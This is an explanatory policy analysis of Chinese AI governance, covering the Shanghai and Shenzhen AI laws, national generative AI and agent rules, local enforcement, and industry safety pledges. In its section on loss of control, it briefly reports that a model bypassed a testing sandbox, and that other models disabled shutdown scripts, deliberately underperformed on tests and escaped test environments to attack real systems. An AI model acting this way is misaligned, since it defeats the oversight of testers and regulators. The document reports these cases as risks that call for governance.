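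A declaration could still strengthen informal pressure by showing companies what officials care about, or by giving officials a text to cite. A pledge with named signatories and specific promises is far more useful for this, because an official can ask a company why it hasn't kept its promises. The Shanghai Declaration gives officials little to ask about, since almost any company could say it was already working on self-discipline.

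## What do Shanghai's and Shenzhen's own AI laws require?

Shanghai and Shenzhen each passed a law on the AI industry in 2022. Unlike the Shanghai Declaration, both laws bind companies, but neither city used its power to create fines. Shanghai's law has no penalty clause, and Shenzhen's refers to other laws for penalties. Both laws sort AI by risk and leave the details to measures that the city governments were to write later.

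Shenzhen passed its AI law on 30 August 2022, and Shanghai passed its own on 22 September. Shanghai's took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's. Both laws predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November. They cover AI products, services and applications but have no separate rules for general-purpose models, which one customer can use for low-risk work and another for high-risk work.

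### Mostly promotion

Shanghai's law, passed by the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, has 72 articles. Three chapters on research, industry and applications contain 51 of them, and the chapter on governance and security contains seven. Shenzhen's law has 73 articles, with 50 in chapters on promoting the industry and ten in the chapter on governance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of Shenzhen's law, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022).

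The promotional articles also create duties, but mostly for city departments. Shanghai's departments must help sought-after AI staff with residence permits, housing and their children's schooling, and must give small companies easy access to public computing power. Shenzhen's industry bureau must report publicly each year on how it has carried out the AI industry plan, but the law doesn't require a yearly report on risk grading or ethics.

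Only about five articles in each law impose safety duties directly on the organisations that develop or use AI. An official interpretation published with Shenzhen's law describes the law's approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". It also cites a central government plan of October 2020 that required Shenzhen to take the lead in emerging fields such as AI and self-driving vehicles. So Shenzhen's law, like the Shanghai Declaration, was partly a task set by the central government.

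### How Shanghai sorts AI by risk

Article 65 of Shanghai's law divides AI products and services into two groups by risk. High-risk ones are subject to "list management" and must pass a compliance review based on the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. Low- and medium-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, which is meant to get them into trial use sooner.

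For example, software that sets insulin doses would probably count as high-risk. Its developer would have to show reviewers that it serves a legitimate need and that people can keep it under control. The developer of a translation app could launch it after disclosing some information, and officials would step in only if something went wrong.

The article leaves out most of what either developer would need to know. It has no criteria for telling high risk from medium risk. It names no reviewing body and does not specify whether a product that fails the review must stay off the market. It is also unclear what developers of lower-risk products must disclose, and whether they must disclose it to the public or only to officials. The word "list" could mean either a list of product types that need review or a register of individual products. The law assigns the procedures to the city government,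 so the system cannot work as intended until the government writes them.

Shanghai's law also encourages testing outside this system, through measures in Article 16 that are all voluntary for companies. Companies or third parties may test algorithm models. If a model affects the public interest, the city encourages those responsible to send the results to its economy and informatization department and explain the algorithm in terms the public can understand. The department is also to explore a filing system for tested models.

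A provision on standards is also voluntary. Organisations whose standards are advanced by both Chinese and international comparison can apply to use an "AI Shanghai Standard" logo, after a third party has evaluated them. The logo could reward a company for good work on privacy or data security.

### Leniency for minor violations

Article 65 also allows Shanghai's departments to list minor violations in AI development that they will not punish. Officials would instead use criticism, guidance and meetings with the company. Regulators also use these meetings, called *yuetan*, to put informal pressure on companies, but here the law presents them as a milder alternative to a penalty.

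According to UDN's *上海推大陸首部省級AI法規 產業發展「輕微違法免罰」*, the reasoning was that scientists would be bolder if they had room for trial and error. China Justice Observer also describes the list as a way to reduce the burden on AI scientists. It writes that the government "will" draw up the list, but the law uses only "may", so departments can decline to make one.

The exemption is also narrower than UDN's headline that minor violations will go unpunished. Departments must follow national law when they write the list, and Article 33 of the Penalty Law already exempts minor violations that the offender corrects in time and that do no harm. A city list could specify which mistakes by AI companies qualify, but it could not excuse a serious data leak on the grounds that the company was trying something new.

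### Two kinds of ethics committee

Both laws require an ethics committee, but Shanghai's mainly advises and Shenzhen's is also supposed to supervise.

Shanghai's committee of experts drafts ethical guidelines, advises government departments, encourages companies to set up their own ethics systems and assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety. Its assessments could help the officials who decide which products are high-risk, but Article 65 does not mention the committee. The committee has no power to make a company answer questions or change a product.

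The July 2025 press release from the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality still listed establishing this committee as one of the city's key actions, almost three years after the law required it. The release may have included finished work. If not, the city was very slow to set up a body that needed little more than a list of members and a secretariat.

Shenzhen's committee must write norms on ethics and *anquan*, publish guidelines and examples of good practice, and study how algorithms affect privacy and employment. It must also "assess and supervise" how the city's AI companies follow the norms. Its role in checking companies is clearer than that of Shanghai's committee, but the law does not let it demand documents, inspect premises or order changes.

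The city's industry bureau handles the committee's daily work and is also responsible for developing the AI industry. Its staff may know the companies well, but they have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass firms the city wants to keep. The bureau also receives reports of violations, which Article 70, in CSET's translation, encourages individuals and organisations to make. The article does not protect employees who report their employers.

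### Shenzhen's risk grading and wider duties

Shenzhen's risk grading resembles Shanghai's. High-risk applications require assessment and a risk warning beforehand, while low- and medium-risk ones require disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards. Shenzhen's law gives slightly more guidance on grading by requiring officials to consider where people use an application and how widely its effects could spread. But it doesn't define the boundaries between grades and, like Shanghai's law, leaves the detailed measures to the city government.

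Article 44 allows a Shenzhen company to run trials of a low-risk product that has no national or local standard, as long as the product meets advanced international standards. This does not apply to areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety. Companies therefore have a reason to argue that their products are low-risk, which makes the missing boundary more important.

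Article 72 contains the broadest safety duty in either law. Organisations that research or apply AI must review their work against ethics and *anquan* norms and assess the possible harm of their products to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. This duty applies regardless of a product's risk grade, so the developers of a medical chatbot and a photo filter would both have to carry out an assessment, though presumably not of the same length. The law sets no method or deadline, and companies need not publish the assessment or send it to anyone.

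Shenzhen also requires companies to explain their algorithms in plain terms when they supply AI for public decisions or for commercial uses that affect the public interest. Shanghai only suggests this. For example, if a Shenzhen city office used software to rank applicants for public housing, the supplier would have to explain what moved an applicant up or down the list.

Both laws ban much the same conduct, including invasion of privacy, discrimination against users, the use of algorithms to overcharge particular customers, and products that endanger national security. Shanghai's ban on discrimination covers age and occupation, while Shenzhen's covers nationality. Shenzhen also prohibits products that endanger mental health, a ban that could apply to a companion chatbot that worsened a user's depression. Neither law mentions loss of control or biological weapons, though the bans on endangering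 security are broad enough to cover a system that caused either kind of harm.

Shenzhen's list of banned conduct ends with any other conduct that violates laws or "ethical and security norms". A voluntary norm written by the ethics committee could therefore help to define what the law prohibits. Article 63 also adopts eight principles for governing AI, from "harmony and friendliness" to "agile governance", which match the non-binding national principles of June 2019 in the same order. A voluntary text thus entered a city's law within about three years, although the text was national and Article 63 creates no specific duty.

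### Which duties carry a penalty?

The table lists the main safety duties in the two laws. Other laws may punish the same conduct.

| Subject | Shanghai | Shenzhen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Listing and compliance review (Art. 65) | Assessment and risk warning beforehand (Art. 66) | None in either law |
| Low- and medium-risk AI | Disclosure beforehand, control afterwards (Art. 65) | Disclosure beforehand, tracking afterwards (Art. 66) | None in either law |
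| Prohibited conduct | Six categories (Art. 67) | Seven categories (Art. 72) | None in Shanghai's law; Shenzhen's refers to other laws |
| Assessing possible harm | No general duty | Ethics review and risk assessment (Art. 72) | None |
| Explaining algorithms | Encouraged (Art. 16) | Required where the public interest is involved (Art. 71) | None |
| Biometric identification, such as face recognition | Technical safeguards and a system for managing algorithms (Art. 68) | No separate duty | None |
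| AI in hiring and managing staff | No discriminatory conditions (Art. 69) | No separate duty | None |
| Public services that use AI | Alternatives for elderly, disabled and other users where needed (Art. 70) | No equivalent duty | None |
| Passing on personal data | No separate duty | Removal of identifying details (Art. 33) | None |
| Company rules and training | No separate duty | Must include ethics and *anquan* (Art. 69) | None |

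Under Article 72 of Shenzhen's AI law, anyone who commits one of the article's prohibited acts is liable under the Civil Code or under laws on national security, personal information and consumer rights. This provision, in the article's last paragraph, applies to violations of "the preceding paragraph", which lists the prohibited acts. Read literally, it does not cover the duty to assess risks, which is in the opening paragraph.

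If a Shenzhen company sells tenant-screening software without first assessing its risks, it breaks Article 72, but officials have no penalty to apply for that alone. If the software then leaks tenants' personal data, officials can act under national data protection law, but they could do so without Shenzhen's law. The ban on violating ethical norms is limited in the same way, because a company can break a norm that no other law enforces.

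The missing assessment could matter more in a civil case. A tenant suing for negligence could argue that a careful developer would have carried out an assessment that local law required. The Guangzhou Internet Court used national AI rules in a similar way in the Ultraman case. A court might not accept the tenant's argument, but it would be stronger than one based on a declaration, because the duty is binding.

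The legislators could have created their own penalties. One likely reason they didn't is that the duties are vague. A risk-grading system with no criteria would fail Wang Kewen's test for adding a penalty, because officials could not identify a breach. Competition between cities may be another reason, since a city that fined developers for poor risk assessments could lose some of them to a city that didn't.

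### Have the cities used these powers?

It is unclear whether Shanghai has ever published its list of high-risk products. A July 2026 report by the Shanghai news service Knews, *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善*, described the risk tiers as something that the 2022 law had "proposed", and mentioned neither a list nor any product that had gone through the review. It also said that companies had difficulty finding a reference point for compliance, and described the advice centre at the Xuhui incubator as the remedy. A working list of high-risk products would have given companies such a reference point, so its absence from the report is some evidence that the city had not produced one.

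The Shanghai government's 2026 legislative work plan, issued on 7 April, lists 59 projects at different stages, and none is a set of measures for grading AI risks. The government could still issue the grading procedures as a normative document, which would not need to be on the plan.

Neither law creates a fine. A regulator could, for example, cite Shanghai's ban on price discrimination in a decision against a shopping app, but would have to impose any fine under another law, such as one on consumer protection. It is unclear whether any regulator has cited either AI law in this way. Counting fines would be a poor measure of the laws' effect, since officials might instead have used the laws in private meetings with companies.

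### The revision of Shanghai's law

Shanghai announced in July 2025 that it was revising its AI law, but there has been little sign of progress since. The city's science and technology commission, STCSM, lists several 2025 policies on wider use of AI, cloud computing, open-source software, robots and AI in manufacturing under the heading of a rapidly improving governance system. All are plans for developing the industry, and the list does not include a revised AI law.

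The revision is also missing from the government's 2026 plan, which lists 21 draft local regulations for submission to the city congress's standing committee that year and 13 more in reserve. This probably means that the government did not expect to submit a new AI law in 2026. The city may not have dropped the revision, though, because the congress can also prepare legislation itself. In mid-July 2026, Knews still presented the 2022 law as Shanghai's AI legislation and did not mention any changes.

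The city does not appear to have released a revised draft, so it is not possible to check whether one uses the Declaration's wording. The existing law already overlaps with the Declaration, but it is almost two years older. It includes different treatment for different levels of risk, self-regulation by industry and AI for elderly care, all of which the Declaration also supports. Article 4 of the law's Chinese text refers to "agile governance" (敏捷治理), which the official English version translates as "flexible governance", and the Declaration calls for "agile" industry norms. The national principles of 2019 already used the phrase "agile governance", so the Declaration's drafters did not necessarily take the wording from Shanghai's law.

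Article 16 would be the easiest place for Shanghai to add the Declaration's testing clause to its law. Legislators could change the article's encouragement to test models into a requirement, at least for high-risk uses, and add a penalty. The government's 2026 plan requires drafters to use legal language and avoid simply copying policy documents, so they could not copy the Declaration's call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace word for word.

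### Rules for particular industries and other cities

Shanghai may add AI duties through industry-specific laws sooner than through its general AI law. In autumn 2026, it invited comments on draft taxi regulations that would replace those of 1995. The draft would ban ride-hailing platforms from using algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same service, and would require them to disclose their commission rates and operating rules, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Draft Taxi Law Opens the Door to Self-Driving Cabs*. It also supports the safe use of self-driving taxis, with guidance from transport and police authorities.

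The draft taxi regulations' ban on price discrimination largely repeats a duty in the 2022 AI law, but it would apply to a specific industry with its own regulator. That should make breaches easier to identify than under a law that covers all of AI. The draft penalises offences such as refusing passengers or abandoning them during a trip, though City News Service does not mention a penalty for unfair pricing. The taxi regulations were on the government's 2026 plan, which makes the AI law's absence from it more significant.

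Beijing also planned an AI law for 2026. In January, the head of the city congress's standing committee presented 36 legislative topics for the year, and GMT8 Press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026) reported that they included regulations to promote the private economy and the AI industry. The standing committee discussed a second draft of the private economy regulation on 26 November. Beijing Daily's account of that meeting does not mention an AI regulation, although the committee may have considered one at another session. Judging by its title, Beijing's AI law would put promotion first, like the Shanghai and Shenzhen laws, and it is not yet clear whether it would add any safety duties.

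## Which national rules bind developers, and who enforces them locally?

National rules supply most of the penalties that Shanghai's and Shenzhen's AI laws lack. The CAC writes many of these rules, often with other ministries, and its local offices apply them to companies in their area. National bodies also published several texts on AI agents and extreme risks in 2026, but most are policy or advice, even where newspapers call them rules.

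### Rules in force

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, keep banned content out of the model's answers, protect what users type in, and run a complaints channel. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by retraining), and report it to the authorities.

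The measures affected companies before they took effect. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the text, then released several major products once the measures were in force, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026).

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a safety assessment and a filing, and officials apply this requirement to most public chatbots. "Filing" covers two procedures. The lighter one, algorithm filing, dates from 2022 rules. The company enters details of its algorithm in a CAC online system within ten working days of launch. The heavier one applies only to generative AI and takes place before launch. The company gives its provincial cyberspace office a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The office examines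 these and tests the model, then passes the case to the CAC. A company that builds on someone else's filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) lists four standards for generative AI that took effect in 2025, three of which are only recommendations. Under the recommended standard on basic security, human assessors check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. Regulators look for these results in a company's filing, so in practice the company can't ignore the standard.

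The fourth standard, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory. It accompanies labelling measures from the CAC and three other agencies. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, which lets a social media platform recognise an uploaded AI-generated video. App stores must also ask developers for evidence of labelling before listing an AI app. The agencies issued the measures as a notice rather than a ministry rule, so penalties have to come from other laws.

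Two more binding texts followed in April 2026. One, issued by the CAC and four other agencies, covers AI companion services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and has been in force since 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares these rules with the December 2025 draft. The final rules ban virtual partners and family members for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. They are less strict on emergencies than the draft, which called for a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text instead calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

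The other April text, on ethics review, applies at an earlier stage of a company's work. The industry ministry and nine other institutions require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The draft called for a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. A company may pay a service centre to do either review, but the same centre can't do both for one project.

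These ethics measures are a trial, and much depends on details still to come. Two state-linked institutes plan standards on how to assess ethical risks and what skills reviewers need. In Global Times (2026), Zeng Yi, who drafted the Beijing AI Principles, presented the measures as putting the aspiration of "AI for Good" into practice. A committee inside a company can stop a project, but its members work for the people who want it to go ahead.

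The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of these texts but the least direct effect on developers. The legislature added it as Article 20 in October 2025, and the revised law took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that it sits in the chapter on support and promotion and gives developers no new obligations. The same revision raised the maximum fines for some older duties, such as removing banned content, and those fines also apply to AI services.

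### Policy, guidance and drafts

The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published a policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. News reports differ on whether it is binding. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes rules that "mandate human oversight", and Reuters also described rules that require developers to act. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the same document guidelines.

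Xinhua's word fits better because the Chinese title, "implementation opinions" (实施意见), is usually used for documents that set out what government departments should work on. In the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the opinions "support the formulation of mandatory standards" for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Officials would have little need to support writing those standards if the opinions already had the same effect.

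The policy still shows fairly clearly which rules may become binding. City News Service reports that agents in high-risk sectors will be subject to filing requirements, mandatory standards and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The government also plans a platform that gives each agent a digital identity, so that investigators can trace what it did. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. The policy also sets a target of 70% adoption in major industries by 2027 and lists 19 uses that the government wants to encourage, so it aims to promote agents at least as much as to restrict them.

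Less than two weeks later, on 19 May, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes the committee's description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The guidelines ask for human control and emergency intervention at key stages. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped write them, which makes it harder for these companies to call the advice impractical, but they are not required to follow it.

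TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The committee developed it with research bodies and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is "not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar point about version 2.0, which it thought could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Developers therefore have good reason to read the framework, although it isn't a ground for fining them.

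The planned mandatory standard for agents is the most likely of these texts to change that. The Standardization Administration of China ordered it in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June. It is the first of 29 planned standards in the order, which also covers heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. The drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response team. They have 18 months, so the standard should be finished around the end of 2027, and companies usually get some time to adapt after that. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first standard of its kind in the world.

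Other agent texts are arriving faster, but with less force:

- In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two.
- On 1 July it issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).
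- On 29 July it opened a two-week consultation on how agents should interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) sees the draft as a move beyond content moderation and controls on training data.
- Another proposed standard, on how agents process data, would require two people to verify some high-impact actions, for example in critical infrastructure. SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes that proposal.
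- Regulators have also approved eight technical documents on connecting agents. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, calls them national standards, but their code, GB/Z, marks them as guidance.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | In force since March 2022 | Yes |
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes |
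| Labelling measures and standard | In force since September 2025 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | No, it describes tasks for the state |
| Ethics review measures | Issued in April 2026, on trial | Yes |
| AI companion rules | In force since July 2026 | Yes |
| Agent policy | Issued in May 2026 | Not directly; it guides later rules |
| Ethics-Safety Guidelines 1.0 | Published in May 2026 | No |
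| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published in September 2026 | No |
| Security standard for agents | In drafting, due around the end of 2027 | Not yet |

### A worked example

Suppose a Shanghai company trains its own model and opens a chatbot to the public. The chatbot answers questions and can also act as an agent, booking train tickets and sending emails for users. The company would go through roughly these steps.

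| Step | Where it comes from | Authority | Penalty | Bearing of the Shanghai Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch: ethics review of the project | 2026 ethics review measures | The company's committee; for high-risk projects, outside experts too | Probably only under other laws | Encourages ethics review |
| Before launch: safety assessment and generative AI filing | 2023 measures; recommended security standard | Shanghai's cyberspace office, then the CAC | Warning, public criticism or order to correct; suspension in serious cases | Encourages testing by risk level |
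| Before launch: labels on AI-generated content | 2025 labelling measures and standard | Cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Under other laws | Wants AI that people can trace, but doesn't mention labels |
| Within ten working days of launch: algorithm filing | 2022 algorithm rules | The CAC | Warning; 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious | None |
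| After launch: removing and reporting illegal content | 2023 measures; Cybersecurity Law | Mainly the cyberspace office | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases | Opposes disinformation, without defining it |
| After launch: protecting personal information | Personal Information Protection Law | Mainly the cyberspace office | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover | Supports privacy protection |
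| After launch: letting users decide, and blocking improper actions by the agent | May 2026 agent policy | None yet | None yet | None; its line on human supervision is about AI used in governance |

The Declaration does not change how the company's launch proceeds. It shares a subject with five of the seven steps, but at none of them does it add a duty, raise a penalty or give an official a reason to refuse the filing.

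The example also shows that little of the current law is about agents. Several provisions apply if the chatbot writes something illegal. But if it misreads a request and buys forty tickets instead of four, the generative AI measures have no specific rule for that kind of action, though the company may owe the customer compensation under ordinary consumer or contract law. The May policy does cover such actions, since under it developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. An official could raise this expectation in a meeting with the company but couldn't fine it for falling short.

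Small changes to the product would change which rules apply. A chatbot built on another company's filed model would normally need only the simpler registration. If the company gave its chatbot a personality and encouraged users to confide in it regularly, the companion rules would probably apply as well. Those rules don't cover a plain office assistant, because the final version exempts productivity tools.

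### Enforcement in Shanghai

The city's cyberspace office does most of the local enforcement. It receives filings, inspects services and can penalise companies. Police, market regulators and the telecoms authority act within their own fields.

Filing is the best-documented part of the national rules. The CAC counted 302 filed services nationwide at the end of 2024, and Shanghai alone reported 157 large models by spring 2026. These figures show how many models got through, but not how many companies failed, gave up or changed their model to pass, which would be better evidence of how strict the process is.

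The office also runs campaigns against misuse. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* reports that the office stepped up action on generative AI to carry out an April directive from Beijing. This was probably the three-month campaign the CAC announced in April 2025, whose targets included services that had skipped filing, apps that "undress" people in photographs, voice cloning without consent and missing labels. After the first phase, the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and some 3,700 accounts, and removed over 960,000 pieces of content.

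Those are national totals, so they don't show how much enforcement took place in Shanghai. They also count every product equally, so taking down a mini-program built in an afternoon adds as much to the total as action against a major chatbot would. The figures do show that nearly all of the campaign concerned content, fraud and people's rights over their own face and voice.

Penalties for individual companies can be modest. In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had generated banned content. It gave the operator a warning and suspended the writing function for 15 days. Losing its only product for two weeks may hurt a small company more than the warning, while a large company would worry more about its next regulatory filing.

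Shanghai both enforces the rules and helps companies comply with them. Mosu Space (模速空间), a large-model incubator in Xuhui district, hosts what Knews describes as the city's first in-person compliance guidance centre for large models. The cyberspace office's figure of more than 100 companies advised may not refer to Mosu Space, so it is unclear how many companies have used the centre.

Demand for the centre comes from the national filing rules and would exist even in a city that had never published a declaration. Knews, however, presents the centre and the Shanghai Declaration as parts of one "Shanghai solution".

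### From content to loss of control

The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations, including the 2023 measures, dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on autonomous agents. The companion rules also address emotional harm. None of these rules requires a developer to check whether a model could resist being switched off or help someone make a biological weapon.

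Part of the reason is that the 2023 measures begin to apply only when AI services are offered to the public. They exempt organisations that develop AI without doing so. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in the journal *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation also exempts the open-sourcing of models. They thought this was good for innovation, but acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and suggested more caution with the most capable ones.

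The exemption matters because some dangers appear before a model's public launch. In August 2026, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. If this happened in a developer's own laboratory, the rules on public chatbots would be of little use.

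The ethics review measures are the main exception, since they apply before research projects proceed. The 2025 draft, which the final text largely follows, called for a second review of projects on highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses with safety or health risks. A committee could use this review to scrutinize an agent that runs machinery or can copy itself, or it could focus on the more familiar topics of privacy and bias. The planned standards for reviewers will probably determine which approach is more common.

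The non-binding texts go much further on loss of control. According to the Reuters report, the framework's first version, in 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. The second version, in 2025, added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It warns that agents may start cyberattacks on their own to complete a legitimate task. Its introduction also raises the possibility that self-improving AI, already a concern in Shanghai's 2018 initiative, could advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it.

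Officials have also become more direct. In late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

The mandatory agent standard could turn some of this concern into law, but perhaps not all of it. Its official English title refers to "general security requirements" for agent applications, and TC260's report on agents concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But the report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Such requirements would help with loss of control even if the drafters meant them for ordinary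 malfunctions, because the same off switch works for both. They would not stop a model from giving useful advice on making a pathogen.

China still has no general AI law, though one could cover both. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Three groups of scholars had published model laws by April. The shortest, from Nanjing University, is 13 pages long and would leave most details to later regulations. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat AI in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk.

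Two articles in state media that same month argued against a single law, saying that the conditions for one weren't yet in place and that a fixed statute would become outdated. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the other model laws, had already suggested in 2025 that lawmakers could add AI provisions to existing laws, such as the one on road traffic. That would suit self-driving cars, but it is harder to see which existing law would require a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company can use it.

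## Do voluntary pledges change what Chinese developers do?

City declarations rarely have company signatories, so nobody can check whether a particular developer has kept a promise under the Shanghai Declaration. The closest evidence comes from pledges that Chinese developers signed themselves, and most of those developers still publish little about how they test their models.

This evidence is more useful for doubting city declarations than for defending them. A company has more reason to act on a specific promise it has signed than on a city's general appeal. If signed promises change little, unsigned declarations probably change even less, but a declaration without signatories might still fail even if a company pledge worked.

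The effect of any pledge is also hard to isolate. Companies that sign pledges need the regulator to accept their filings, want to sell abroad and watch what their competitors publish, and any of these may be why a company sets up a safety team.

### The AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments, which the AI Industry Alliance launched. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

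The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six promises. Each company is to:

- appoint a head of AI safety and a team to assess risks;
- have testers attack its models to find weaknesses ("red teaming") before each release or update;
- protect training data and users' data;
- secure its hardware and software;
- tell the public what its models can and cannot do;
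- research the risks of frontier systems.

The signatories include Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Two developers of large models, StepFun and Moonshot, are not among them. Moonshot made Kimi K3, which reportedly bypassed a British testing sandbox in 2026.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project replied that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength severely limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do on their own. Both could be right, since companies can sign similar promises but differ greatly in how free they are to keep them.

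CAICT followed up by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. By July its website had short summaries of 43 practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found these fairly generic, with little detail on individual companies. Unlike the Shanghai Declaration, the commitments came with some reporting, but the summaries are of limited use for checking what each company did.

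### The 2025 renewal

CnAISDA, the national AI safety network, released a revised version at WAIC on 26 July 2025. The first five promises stayed the same in substance. A new seventh promise covers international dialogue, sharing experience of risk assessment, and teaching the public about AI.

Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also joined by then. They make phones and telecoms equipment or sell cybersecurity products, and the large-model developers missing from the pledge still had not joined.

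In the sixth promise of the 2024 text, companies undertook to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and in robots and other machines run by AI. CAICT's revised *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) replaces this with a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, so a company could keep the new promise in full without checking whether its agent might do something dangerous that nobody wanted.

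Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek was part of the second round. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the company as conspicuously absent, but Concordia AI reported that the five newcomers joined the original 17, which would still include DeepSeek. The wording of the 2025 text may explain the difference, because it presents the framework as launched by CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. A critic of the AI Frontiers article argued that no company had yet signed the new version, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the old one. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it backed out.

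CnAISDA is poorly equipped to check on developers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test models itself. Its address and phone number belong to Tsinghua University. In autumn 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it had no dedicated staff or budget, although an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government supported it.

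Some of its members do test models. CAICT promised to follow up on the 2025 framework through disclosure and testing, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of assessments. Companies are invited to register for these, so a company that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to.

### Compliance with the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, are a better test because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for severe risks, and outsiders can check whether they did. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. By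 early 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories.

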